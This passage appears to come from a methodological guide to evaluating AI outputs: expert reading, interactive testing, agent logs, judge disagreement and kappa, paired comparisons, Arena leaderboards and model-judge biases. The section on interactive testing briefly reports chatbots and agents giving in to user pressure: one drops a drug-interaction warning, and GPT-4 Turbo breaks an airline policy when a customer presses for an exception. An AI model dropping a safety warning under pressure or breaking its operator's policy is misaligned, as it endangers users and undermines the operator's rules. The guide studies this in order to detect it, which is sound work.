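Even so, people may agree more about the faults in a text than about its overall quality. In a written survey for *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields including writing, linguistics, philosophy and computing to define "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI text. They coded the answers until no new codes appeared, and eventually settled on seven: density (how much a text conveys for its length), relevance, factuality, bias, structure, coherence and tone.

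Three copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, then read news articles by people and by AI, along with short AI answers to search queries. They first said whether each text was slop and then marked the faulty passages. Between 64% and 80% of what one editor marked in the articles overlapped with another's marks, depending on the pair. But they agreed on whether a whole text was slop about as often as they would have by guessing. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 overall and from −0.15 to 0.29 for news articles alone.

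The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. The overlap figures aren't corrected for chance, and a text that neither editor marked counts as perfect agreement. One editor also marked more than three times as many passages per article as another, which makes overlaps more likely. Kappa can look too low when one verdict is much rarer than the other, and the editors called only about a third of the texts slop.

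The editors were still more likely to call a text slop when they had marked more passages in it (a correlation of 0.63). They seem to have weighed the faults differently. For news articles, one editor's verdicts were related to density, relevance, factuality and bias, while another's were related only to density. The faults that predicted a slop verdict also varied with the purpose of the text. Irrelevance and poor tone were among the best predictors for news articles, while factual errors and bad structure predicted it for the search answers. GPT-5 and two older models did poorly with the same guide, calling at most 8% of the texts slop.

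### Interactive testing by experts

A fixed set of prompts can't follow up on an answer. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), which covers voice systems that can listen while they speak, criticizes pre-recorded tests for this. The test logs the system's response, but the next question stays the same whatever the response was, whereas a human partner would adapt.

An expert tester starts with a realistic task and some idea of what could go wrong. A pharmacist might ask a chatbot whether someone on a blood thinner can take ibuprofen, and get a correct warning. The pharmacist then pushes back, writing that the pain is unbearable and that a doctor said it would be fine. If the chatbot drops the warning, the pharmacist starts again, changing one thing at a time to find out whether the mention of a doctor or the repeated asking caused the change. The pharmacist saves the full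 conversation and adds comments.

Pushing back can reveal differences between systems with similar scores. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent must serve a simulated airline customer while following a written policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break the policy on tasks where the customer pressed for an exception. The simulated customer followed instructions, and an expert can also try things that the instructions don't cover. Testers may sense a problem before they can define it, as some at OpenAI did before the company released a 2025 update to GPT-4o that it soon withdrew.

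Results from interactive testing are hard to compare because each tester has a different conversation, so two systems never face quite the same questions. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes this problem among ordinary users, who try out models with their own prompts and criteria and whose findings remain scattered. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) says that fixed tests put every model in the same situation but reflect real use poorly. Testing with people is also slow and expensive, as *Dialogue Systems Engineering* (2025) notes. A team can get some of the benefits of both methods by turning each failure that an expert finds into a script and running it many times on every system. These scripts only check for known failures, so the team still needs experts to find new ones.

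### Reading what agents did

An AI agent leaves a transcript, or log, of its steps, so an evaluator can read how it reached a result. Transcripts sometimes show that the score itself is wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a case where the benchmark scored an agent as failing even though it had correctly listed the five book recommendations the task called for. Transcripts also show how genuine failures happened, while a pass rate counts them all the same. In one, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". Of 122 genuine failures, 39% involved poor checking or a poor response to feedback like this, and 35% involved poor planning.

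Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The benchmark's strictest common score is the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five attempts. Across 13 models, this score averaged 20.8% on the full benchmark and 40.0% without the faulty tasks.

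Part of that rise was predictable, because the researchers looked for faulty tasks among those that almost every agent failed. But they checked every task by hand, and they later learned that another team had already found many of the same errors. Their judgments about the tasks are therefore more reliable than the exact size of the increase.

Reading logs can also uncover problems in the test setup. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) evaluated an agent supplied with τ-Bench and found only afterwards, when analysing the logs, that the agent's instructions contained examples from the benchmark.

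### Can reading find what nobody foresaw?

The main argument for qualitative work is that it finds faults nobody thought to test for. It depends on four premises:

1. A metric registers only what its designer built it to register.
2. Some outputs have important faults that the designer didn't foresee.
3. A competent reader can notice a fault without looking for it.
4. What the reader notices is real and matters for the purpose at hand.

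If all four hold, reading will reveal important faults that a metric misses.

An odd score can lead someone to a fault that the metric's designer never considered, even though the metric can't identify that fault. Kirgis and colleagues knew where to read because they saw tasks that almost every agent failed, and cases where stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Reading and scoring therefore work better together than that limitation implies.

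The examples from τ-Bench support the claim that designers overlook important faults. Kirgis and colleagues accept that, in theory, a better benchmark wouldn't have these gaps, but they argue that even careful designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find in a long task.

Readers sometimes notice things they weren't looking for, such as the missing Romanian customs, but they don't do so reliably. The experts in Lu and colleagues' comparison had hundreds of records to read and still had no category for agents that announced a new plan and then ignored it.

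The last premise is the weakest, because a reader can misinterpret an output or care about something its users don't. One clear case that others can check shows that a fault occurs, but not that it is common. If a reader finds no faults, there may still be some.

### Safeguards for readers

Small samples miss rare faults. If one output in 50 contains a certain fault, someone who reads 20 random outputs has about a two-in-three chance of missing it, and would need to read about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Estimating how common a fault is also requires a random sample. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports an audit of transcripts from 15 benchmarks. The share with a flaw that affected the score ranged from 0% to 67%, but five of the transcript sets contained only transcripts that had already looked suspicious, so their percentages can't be applied to the whole benchmark.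 Searching suspicious cases is a good way to discover faults, but a team should keep those cases separate from its random sample.

Selective quotation is a related danger. Anyone with a thousand outputs can find three terrible or excellent ones to quote. To prevent this, the team applies its categories, once they are stable, to a fresh random sample and reports the count beside the quotation, for example that 14 of 200 answers invented a fact about the user. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) similarly rates broken tools on a scale from 0 for no evidence of a problem to 3 for one that made the agent fail. If a model does the counting, Kirgis and colleagues advise checking its labels against people's on examples that weren't used to write the definitions. A count doesn't measure importance, so a rare but dangerous fault still needs its own description.

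Readers also tend to see what they expect. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) asked annotators to review existing error marks, and secretly added false ones to text that nobody had marked. The researchers expected the annotators to keep almost none of the false marks. The annotators usually did delete or change them, but they kept more than expected. Blinding reduces this effect. Readers shouldn't know which system produced an output, what score it received or what other readers thought of it. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the benchmark's own verdict from the models they used to look for faulty tasks. Blinding isn't always possible. Baluta necessarily knew which language each reply was in, though a second assessor could have worked without knowing Baluta's hypotheses.

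Blinding doesn't help readers catch errors hidden by polished writing. An invented quotation attributed to a real scientist can look convincing until someone searches for it. A second reader helps, especially one who knows the subject and checks each claim against its source while the first reader judges the whole.

The second reader should mark the text before seeing the first reader's marks, because those marks can mislead, as the false marks did. Comparing notes afterwards is still useful. In Shaib and colleagues' trial round, five editors worked alone and then met to discuss their marks. Most of their disagreements turned out to be about terminology, such as whether "fluency" meant natural language or correct grammar, and about how much to mark. Few were about the passages themselves.

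## Disagreement among judges

Two careful judges can score the same answer separately and reach opposite verdicts. The usual response is to average their scores, but whether that helps depends on why they disagreed.

### Four causes

Suppose two nurses rate a chatbot's answers to parents of feverish children. They disagree about one answer because the first nurse skipped its last paragraph, which gives the wrong dose. The disagreement comes from carelessness, and she would change her rating if someone pointed out the wrong dose.

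A judge's standard can also drift during grading. After 80 poor answers, a nurse may give a 4 to an answer that would have earned a 3 that morning. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, describe a Californian study in which readers unknowingly marked the same two essays twice, a year apart, on a six-point scale. Only 20% of the second scores matched the first, and 17% differed by more than two points. Evidence on the direction of drift is mixed. Markers of history papers in one study were stricter on the second day than on the first, but research on English school exams found no trend over the marking period.

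Judges may disagree because the question is ambiguous. When asked whether an answer is "complete", one nurse checks that it covers what the parent asked, while the other checks that it covers everything a nurse would mention. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found subjective terms like this, with no concrete definition, in about half of the rubrics that people had written and in most of those that models had generated.

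Judges who understand the question in the same way may still disagree because their values or expertise differ. For example, one nurse may think a chatbot should send every worried parent to a doctor, while another thinks needless visits do harm too. In another case, only one of the nurses may know that a rash the parent mentioned in passing is a warning sign.

To find out why judges disagree, a team can have each judge rate some answers twice without saying which ones are repeated. A judge who rates the same answer differently has been careless or has changed standards over time. If each judge is consistent but they differ from each other, the team can ask for their reasons and reword the question to make it clearer. Any disagreement that remains probably comes from differences in values or expertise.

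### What averaging removes and what it hides

Averaging works best against carelessness, because random mistakes go in both directions and partly cancel out. *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes a 1964 experiment in which four biology teachers marked 290 exam scripts. The correlation between two teachers' marks averaged 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. It rose to 0.84 when the researcher compared the average marks of pairs of teachers. The standard formula predicts only 0.78 for pairs with no teacher in common, so pairs that shared a teacher may explain part of the rise.

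Averaging the judges' scores cancels out drift only if the judges drift differently. If they all grow stricter as they read the answers in the same order, later answers get lower average scores, so each judge should get the answers in a different random order.

A constant difference in strictness between judges is easier to handle. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four people rated models' replies to a user with worsening delusions. On the main scale, one rater averaged 2.47 and the others between 2.09 and 2.21. The researchers used the median of the four ratings, which limited that rater's influence. Differences in strictness matter more when each judge sees different outputs, because a system can then score lower just because a stricter judge rated it.

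Averaging judges' scores hides ambiguity and differences in values. If one nurse gives an answer about a sick child a 1 because it doesn't send the child to a doctor, and another gives it a 5 for the same reason, the mean of 3 suggests a mediocre answer, though neither nurse thinks it is mediocre. Adding more nurses would make the mean more precise without making it more meaningful. Averaging can be even worse when judges differ in expertise. If only one judge in three recognizes a dangerous rash, the average dilutes the only correct verdict, and the team would do better to look up the symptom.

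### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs to which two judges give the same verdict. It can be high by luck when most verdicts are the same. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician and psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each call 90 of 100 answers good, and they agree on 86 answers.

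| | Second judge: good | Second judge: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge: good | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| First judge: bad | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If each judge had given 90 "good" verdicts at random, both would have said "good" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "bad" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. The 86% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because, as the table shows, the judges agreed on only three of the 17 answers that at least one of them called bad.

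If each judge had called 50 answers good and they had still agreed on 86, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72. When one verdict is very common, kappa can be low even though agreement is high. Statisticians call this a paradox, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains. In *WHBench* (2026), for example, two model judges rating answers about women's health agreed on 91.7% of the ratings for equity, but kappa was only 0.153.

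A low kappa in such a case doesn't prove that the judges are poor, because a sample with so few bad answers gives little evidence either way about whether they can recognise one. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, the raters agreed more about four models that behaved almost identically throughout than about any others, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for more than two judges, was close to zero or negative for those four.

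Percentages can mislead too, especially when the definition of agreement is loose. For *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about papers on microbes and cancer. At least two of them chose the same option on 92% of the questions, yet alpha was 0.34. This definition of agreement is easy to meet, since two of any three people must agree on a yes-or-no question. Publishing the percentage, kappa and the full table of verdicts together is safest.

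### A century of essay marking

In 1912, Starch and Elliott asked 142 teachers to mark copies of the same English exam paper out of 100. According to Meadows and Billington, the marks ranged from 50 to 98. Marks for a geometry paper varied even more, although Starch and Elliott had expected mathematics to be marked more consistently. They thought one reason was that some teachers took untidy presentation into account and others ignored it. If so, the teachers disagreed partly because it was unclear whether they were meant to mark presentation.

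Examiners also disagree with themselves. United Press Association's *Chance of Pass* reported on a 1930s British inquiry led by Sir Philip Hartog, in which 14 experienced examiners marked 15 school exam scripts that had all originally received the same moderate mark. They gave the scripts more than 40 different marks. When they marked them again 12 to 19 months later, they changed their verdict of fail, pass or credit in 92 of 210 cases. The Spectator's *The Examiners Examined* called choosing scripts with the same mark a curious way to investigate an exam. This choice exaggerates the disagreement, because examiners agree less about work of similar quality than about a mixture of excellent and terrible work.

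For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 essays by college freshmen of widely varying ability on a nine-point scale. The readers included English teachers, scientists, lawyers, editors and business executives, and they received no common standard. They gave 94% of the essays at least seven different grades out of the nine possible, and the median correlation between readers was 0.31.

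More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader. The rest included substantial agreement about general merit and systematic differences that Diederich and colleagues traced to five "schools of thought". The grades therefore reflected something in the essays, but they also depended heavily on who read them.

Modern exam boards train their markers and give them detailed mark schemes. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira compared examiners' marks in England with "definitive" marks set by senior examiners. They estimated that a student's chance of receiving the definitive overall grade was 96% for one mathematics qualification but only 52% for one in English language and literature. In every subject, at least 95% of students would be within one grade of the definitive one. They acknowledge that an answer may have more than one legitimate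 mark, but the boards' systems record only one.

### Two committees, the same papers

Research also has no answer key. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submitted papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, reanalysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported on the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The committees in 2021 didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

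| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Kappa, calculated from the published counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | About half |

The 2021 figures slightly overstate agreement. They count 118 papers as agreements because the authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees' disagreement rate is 26.6% and kappa falls to 0.31.

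The committees agreed least about the best work. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Judges asked to pick the best few AI outputs are likely to disagree in a similar way.

Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed both sets of reviews to the senior reviewers who had handled the disputed papers. In 48% of their responses, they said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious fault that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, and sometimes the two disagreed about how much the contribution was worth. These percentages are rough, since the survey covered only 99 of the 203 papers and reviewers may be reluctant to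 admit a mistake.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a reviewer's score reflected personal opinion. After adjusting for how strict or generous each reviewer was in general, they found that about half of the remaining variation in scores was shared by a paper's reviewers and half was specific to individual reviewers. They call the shared part "objective" quality, but it would also include any fashion or prejudice the reviewers had in common.

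Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citation counts seven years later (0.05). The correlation was weak among rejected papers (0.22), which suggests that reviewers were better at spotting poor papers than at ranking good ones. However, citations are only a proxy for a paper's value, and the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

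### Experts who grade AI outputs

Recent studies of AI outputs have found agreement among judges ranging from poor to excellent. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether five models' answers were correct. They agreed on 80% to 89% of the answers, depending on the model, and the average kappa was 0.61. The percentages overstated agreement most for the two weakest models, which got only about one answer in seven right.

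Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found far less agreement about mental health. Three certified psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 replies from four models. Their intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the rubric's eight factors, below the common minimum of 0.40. This measure is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage.

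The psychiatrists differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so carelessness doesn't explain their disagreement well. In interviews, they described different priorities. One orientation put safety first, another emphasised keeping the person engaged, and a third gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averages of such ratings are "arithmetic compromises" that erase real professional differences.

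The interviews make it plausible that the judges differ in their values, but three people are too few to show whether those differences reflect schools of thought or personal habits. Some of the gap may arise because some judges score more strictly than others, which a statistical adjustment could correct. The intraclass correlation also falls when the outputs are similar in quality, as replies from several good models may be.

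*Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports much higher agreement. Five experts rated diagnoses and treatments from models and doctors, with intraclass correlations from 0.75 for instructions on taking the medicine to 0.94 for the Western diagnosis. These figures measure the reliability of the five experts' average rating. The standard conversion gives about 0.37 and 0.76 for a single expert, still above the psychiatrists' range. The subject matter probably explains part of the difference, since rating a diagnosis leaves less room for personal priorities than rating a reply to someone in despair.

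### Does agreement make a judgement valid?

High agreement doesn't make judgments valid, as Sadler illustrates with an imaginary comma-counting program. Teachers who marked essays only on spelling would also agree almost perfectly, as would judges who shared a bias, such as a preference for longer answers among model judges. Cortes and Lawrence argue that when some errors are inevitable, varied errors may be better than consistent ones, which would keep out the same kind of paper every time.

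Whether agreement is necessary is more contested. Meadows and Billington state the usual objection to disagreement, that a mark can't be valid if it depends on who does the marking. In classical test theory, the standard mathematical account of exam scores, a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. The median correlation between Diederich's readers was 0.31. If that is the reliability of one reader's grade, the grade's correlation with the essay's true merit can't exceed about 0.56.

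This objection applies to a single judge's score, but an average of several judges' scores can be reliable even when the individual judges don't agree closely. By the same theory, the average grade from ten such readers would have a reliability of about 0.82, which raises the ceiling to about 0.90.

The theory also assumes that each essay has one true score and that disagreement is random error. When judges differ in values, there may be no single true score. The evaluation might then measure how a profession regards a reply, and the accurate result could be that 60% of psychiatrists find it too blunt. That result still has to be reliable, meaning that another panel chosen in the same way would split in about the same proportions. Some form of reliability is therefore always necessary, but the pattern of verdicts can be reliable even when individual judges disagree.

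Forcing judges to agree can make a score less valid. Meadows and Billington note that a stricter mark scheme often raises reliability but denies high marks to good answers that its writers didn't foresee. In Hartog's inquiry, examiners disagreed sharply about one university candidate, number nine. The Spectator guessed that he seemed original to some examiners and a crank to others. Nobody had recorded enough about him to check, but if the guess was right, their disagreement contained information that an average mark would have lost.

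### When to report the spread

Averaging the judges' ratings is usually adequate for comparing systems over many outputs, if every judge rates every system and the disagreements look random. In *WHBench*, the two model judges gave the same overall label to only 51.6% of answers, with a kappa of 0.238. They still ranked the models being tested in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

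The spread of ratings matters more when someone has to decide about a single output, or when the judges split into groups with opposing views. Four ratings of 3 have the same mean as ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5, but the first set suggests a mediocre answer and the second suggests a disagreement worth investigating. A team should report how many judges gave each rating and the main reasons on each side. If the judges represent different groups, such as patients and doctors, it should report each group separately.

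When only one judge warns of danger, the team should find out whether the warning is true before it calculates anything. For example, one physician in five might say that an answer could kill someone.

Evaluators also need to know how often experts accept work already known to be acceptable, since even METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes that their projects had merged.

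## Ratings, paired comparisons and model judges

An evaluator can turn holistic judgements into numbers by asking a person to rate each output on a scale or to choose the better of two outputs. A language model can replace the person in either task. None of these methods requires a list of criteria, but each depends on assumptions that are easy to forget once the numbers are in a table.

### Rating scales

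Suppose a clinic has two systems draft replies to patients, and a nurse rates each draft from 1 to 5. A 3 means she has to rewrite part of the draft, which takes 20 minutes. A 4 means she changes a few words, which takes two minutes, and a 5 means she sends it as it is. The first system's drafts get 4, 4 and 4, and the second's get 5, 5 and 3. The second system has the higher average, 4.33 against 4, but its drafts take the nurse 20 minutes to fix, while the first system's take six.

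The average misleads here because it treats the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 as equal, when one is worth 18 minutes of the nurse's time and the other is worth two. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens called a scale with equal steps, like a thermometer's, an interval scale. He called a scale that gives only an order, like places in a race, an ordinal scale. Averaging ratings treats them as an interval scale, but usually nobody has checked that their steps are equal.

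Some evaluators try to solve this by telling graders to treat every step on the scale as the same size. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, gave this instruction to people grading school essays from 1 to 6. But it doesn't specify how much better an essay has to be to move up a step.

Averaging ratings also lets good outputs make up for bad ones. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 have a higher average than three ratings of 3, even if the 1 went to a reply that told a patient to double her dose.

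However the steps on the scale are spaced, one system's average will be at least as high as another's if, at every point, at least as large a share of its outputs is rated at that point or above. Neither of the nurse's two systems meets this condition, because one has more 5s and the other has more drafts rated 4 or above. The clinic would do better to compare the share of drafts she can send within two minutes.

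### From Thurstone to the classroom

A harsh nurse and a lenient one may give the same two drafts different ratings but still agree on which is better. The psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in 1927 how to turn such choices into measurements. He assumed that an item's apparent merit varies around an average along a bell curve, so the closer two items are in average merit, the more often the worse one will seem better. The share of judges who choose A over B therefore indicates how far apart the two are. If half choose A, there is no gap. If 75% do, the gap is about 0.67 times the standard deviation of the difference in apparent merit. Thurstone applied the method to things that can't be measured physically, such as the seriousness of crimes.

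Schools use a descendant of this method called comparative judgement. No More Marking, a British company that offers the procedure, explains it in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* Many teachers compare pieces of writing two at a time, deciding which is better overall, and an algorithm combines their decisions into a scale. The teachers don't need to compare every pair. A hundred essays make 4,950 pairs, but if each essay appears in 20 comparisons, the teachers make only 1,000 decisions. Two essays that are never compared with each other are linked through other essays that both were compared with.

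*Comparative Judgement*, by the English exam board AQA, describes some drawbacks of the method. It can take far more time than ordinary marking when there are many items, and judges who skim a long essay may miss much of its merit. It is also hard to tell why the judges decided as they did, so a student who thinks a mark is unfair has few grounds for appeal.

Comparisons are also relative, so if two answers both give the wrong dose for a child, one of them still wins. An evaluator can address this by adding a few outputs of known quality, such as one that is barely safe to send, and seeing which of the others rank above them.

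### The Bradley-Terry formula

In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula for paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

P(A beats B) = a ÷ (a + b)

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time. Then a = 0.75 × (a + b), so 0.25a = 0.75b, and a is three times b. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 3 and 1 give the same win rate as 300 and 100.

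The formula also makes predictions that an evaluator can check against real votes. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A must be nine times as strong as C and should beat it 90% of the time.

Some sets of votes can't fit the formula. Suppose three patient leaflets are compared in pairs, with 100 votes on each pair. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and C beats A 60 times. To match these results, a would have to be 1.5 times b, b 1.5 times c, and c 1.5 times a, so a would have to be 3.375 times itself. The usual fitting method chooses strengths that predict each item's actual number of wins. Each leaflet won 100 of its 200 comparisons, so the method gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair.

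Three leaflets that really did split every vote evenly would get the same scores, so the scores don't show the pattern. The pattern matters to a clinic choosing between only A and B, which should pick A.

A cycle like this doesn't require careless judges. Suppose the leaflets differ in three qualities:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
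| Warmth | C | A | B |

A judge who always picks the leaflet that is better on more qualities will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If only some judges decide this way and the rest choose at random, the votes can split 60 to 40.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two model judges, both now old, for such inconsistencies. GPT-4-Turbo's choices among three models' answers were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of instructions, and most often when the three models were similar in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%. Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's choices over all the instructions showed no cycles among whole models, so the extreme case above may be rare on a leaderboard.

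The researchers did find a milder version of the problem. When every model was compared with one fixed opponent, as on some leaderboards, the ranking changed with the choice of opponent. Comparing every pair of models and then fitting the Bradley-Terry formula removed the need to choose an opponent. It also raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes, though only from 95.0% to 96.4%. Publishing the win rate for each pair beside the overall scores would let readers see any cycle.

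### How chatbot leaderboards compute scores

The human votes came from a website, now called Arena, that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Visitors can also compare models whose names they know, but those votes don't affect the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the rankings, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

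A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe this calculation in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* as a logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each model's score is the logarithm of its strength, and its chance of winning depends on the difference between its score and its opponent's. Leaderboards often convert these scores to the Elo scale used to rank chess players. On that scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a strength ratio of 3 is a lead of about 191 points.

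Small leads may be due to chance, so Arena also publishes a range of possible ranks for each model. Suppose a model scores 1,494, with a confidence interval from 1,486 to 1,502. It could rank first if no other model's interval lies entirely above 1,502, and as low as fourth if three other models' intervals reach above 1,486. The range accounts for chance variation in the votes, but it doesn't show whether people voted for the right reasons.

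Voters may reward length and formatting as well as content. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues added variables to the regression for the two answers' differences in length, headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. When they first made this correction in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Li and colleagues recognise that the correction may also remove some real merit, since explaining more can make an answer longer.

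Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more biases in human votes. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons partway through the conversation. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added both effects to its regression in May. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for how long each answer took to load, as well as for length and formatting. These adjustments can't correct a bias that nobody has measured. They also can't stop a developer from privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigated.

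Votes are less suitable for agents because an agent's work may take many steps that a visitor never reads. In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of agents that also counts behaviour, such as whether users download the resulting files or ask for another attempt. These measures have had faults. One scored models on whether they fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Another used simple rules to detect failed commands and sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search as a failure. Arena replaced those rules with a model judge in October.

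### Model judges and their biases

A model judge receives a prompt containing the original task, one or two outputs, and an instruction such as "Choose the better answer." It returns a verdict, usually with reasons, and a program records the verdict. The reasons can help a person check the verdict, though they may not be what produced it.

Researchers have long worried that the order of two answers affects a judge's verdict, and some recent tests support this. On a 2026 benchmark cited by Soumik (2026), eight of nine judges tended to pick the first answer regardless of its content. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that some judges that handle images as well as text were also sensitive to order. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) concludes that order now matters very little, after a test in which five judges compared identical answers and could declare a tie. None favoured either position by more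 than four percentage points. But this test was easy, because a judge only had to notice that the two texts were the same. Order is more likely to matter when the answers differ and are close in quality.

Length affects some judges much more than others. Soumik paired answers with versions that were nearly three times as long but supposedly no better. The table shows how much more often each judge chose the longer version than the shorter one, in percentage points.

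| Judge | Lead of the longer version |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 |
| GPT-4o | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 |

With only 50 pairs, Claude's figure is a net difference of six choices. That difference may not reflect a bias, since padding is a fault. When Soumik cut the shorter answer off so that it was incomplete, each of the five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

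Formatting had an even larger effect. Four of the five judges preferred headings and lists to plain prose with the same content, by between 40 and 76 points. Formatted text might be easier to read, so two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges. Two people are too few to establish what readers want, but the gap is large. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) similarly found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with separate measures of safety, knowledge and instruction-following.

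Judges may also favour their own writing. This is hard to measure, because when a strong model picks its own answer, that answer may be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers to which two other models had given almost equal scores. They compared how often a judge chose its own answer with a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Of 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three did neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. But the two scoring models have preferences too, which may have affected which pairs counted as almost equal.

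*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for many earlier findings of self-preference. A judge that can't answer a question may also be unable to recognise a good answer, and so may choose its own bad answer by guesswork. The researchers replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. If the judge was guessing, it should have been about as likely to choose the replacement. On one set of open-ended questions, a small Qwen model gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of being better, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across the repeated experiments, only about half of the apparent self-preference remained statistically significant. The bias therefore seems to be real in some judges but smaller than earlier work suggested.

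### Checks on a model judge

The simplest check is to run every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and record a tie if the verdict changes. Soumik's most successful method did this and asked the judge to reason step by step and score five qualities before deciding. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes by 11.5 percentage points. The highest agreement from any judge was still only 71.0%, with a kappa of 0.549.

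A team can also plant pairs for which it knows the right verdict, such as an answer and a padded copy of it. It should compare the judge's verdicts with people's on a sample of real work, and it should avoid having a model rank its own outputs. Yang and colleagues found that making judges choose on one quality at a time reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among the most biased models.

Overall agreement with people isn't enough to choose a judge, because, as *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns, it can hide the biases of individual judges. Suppose two judges each agreed with people 80% of the time, but one made scattered mistakes while the other always picked the longer answer when the choice was close. The second would be much worse for comparing a wordy model with a concise one.

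### How closely model judges match people

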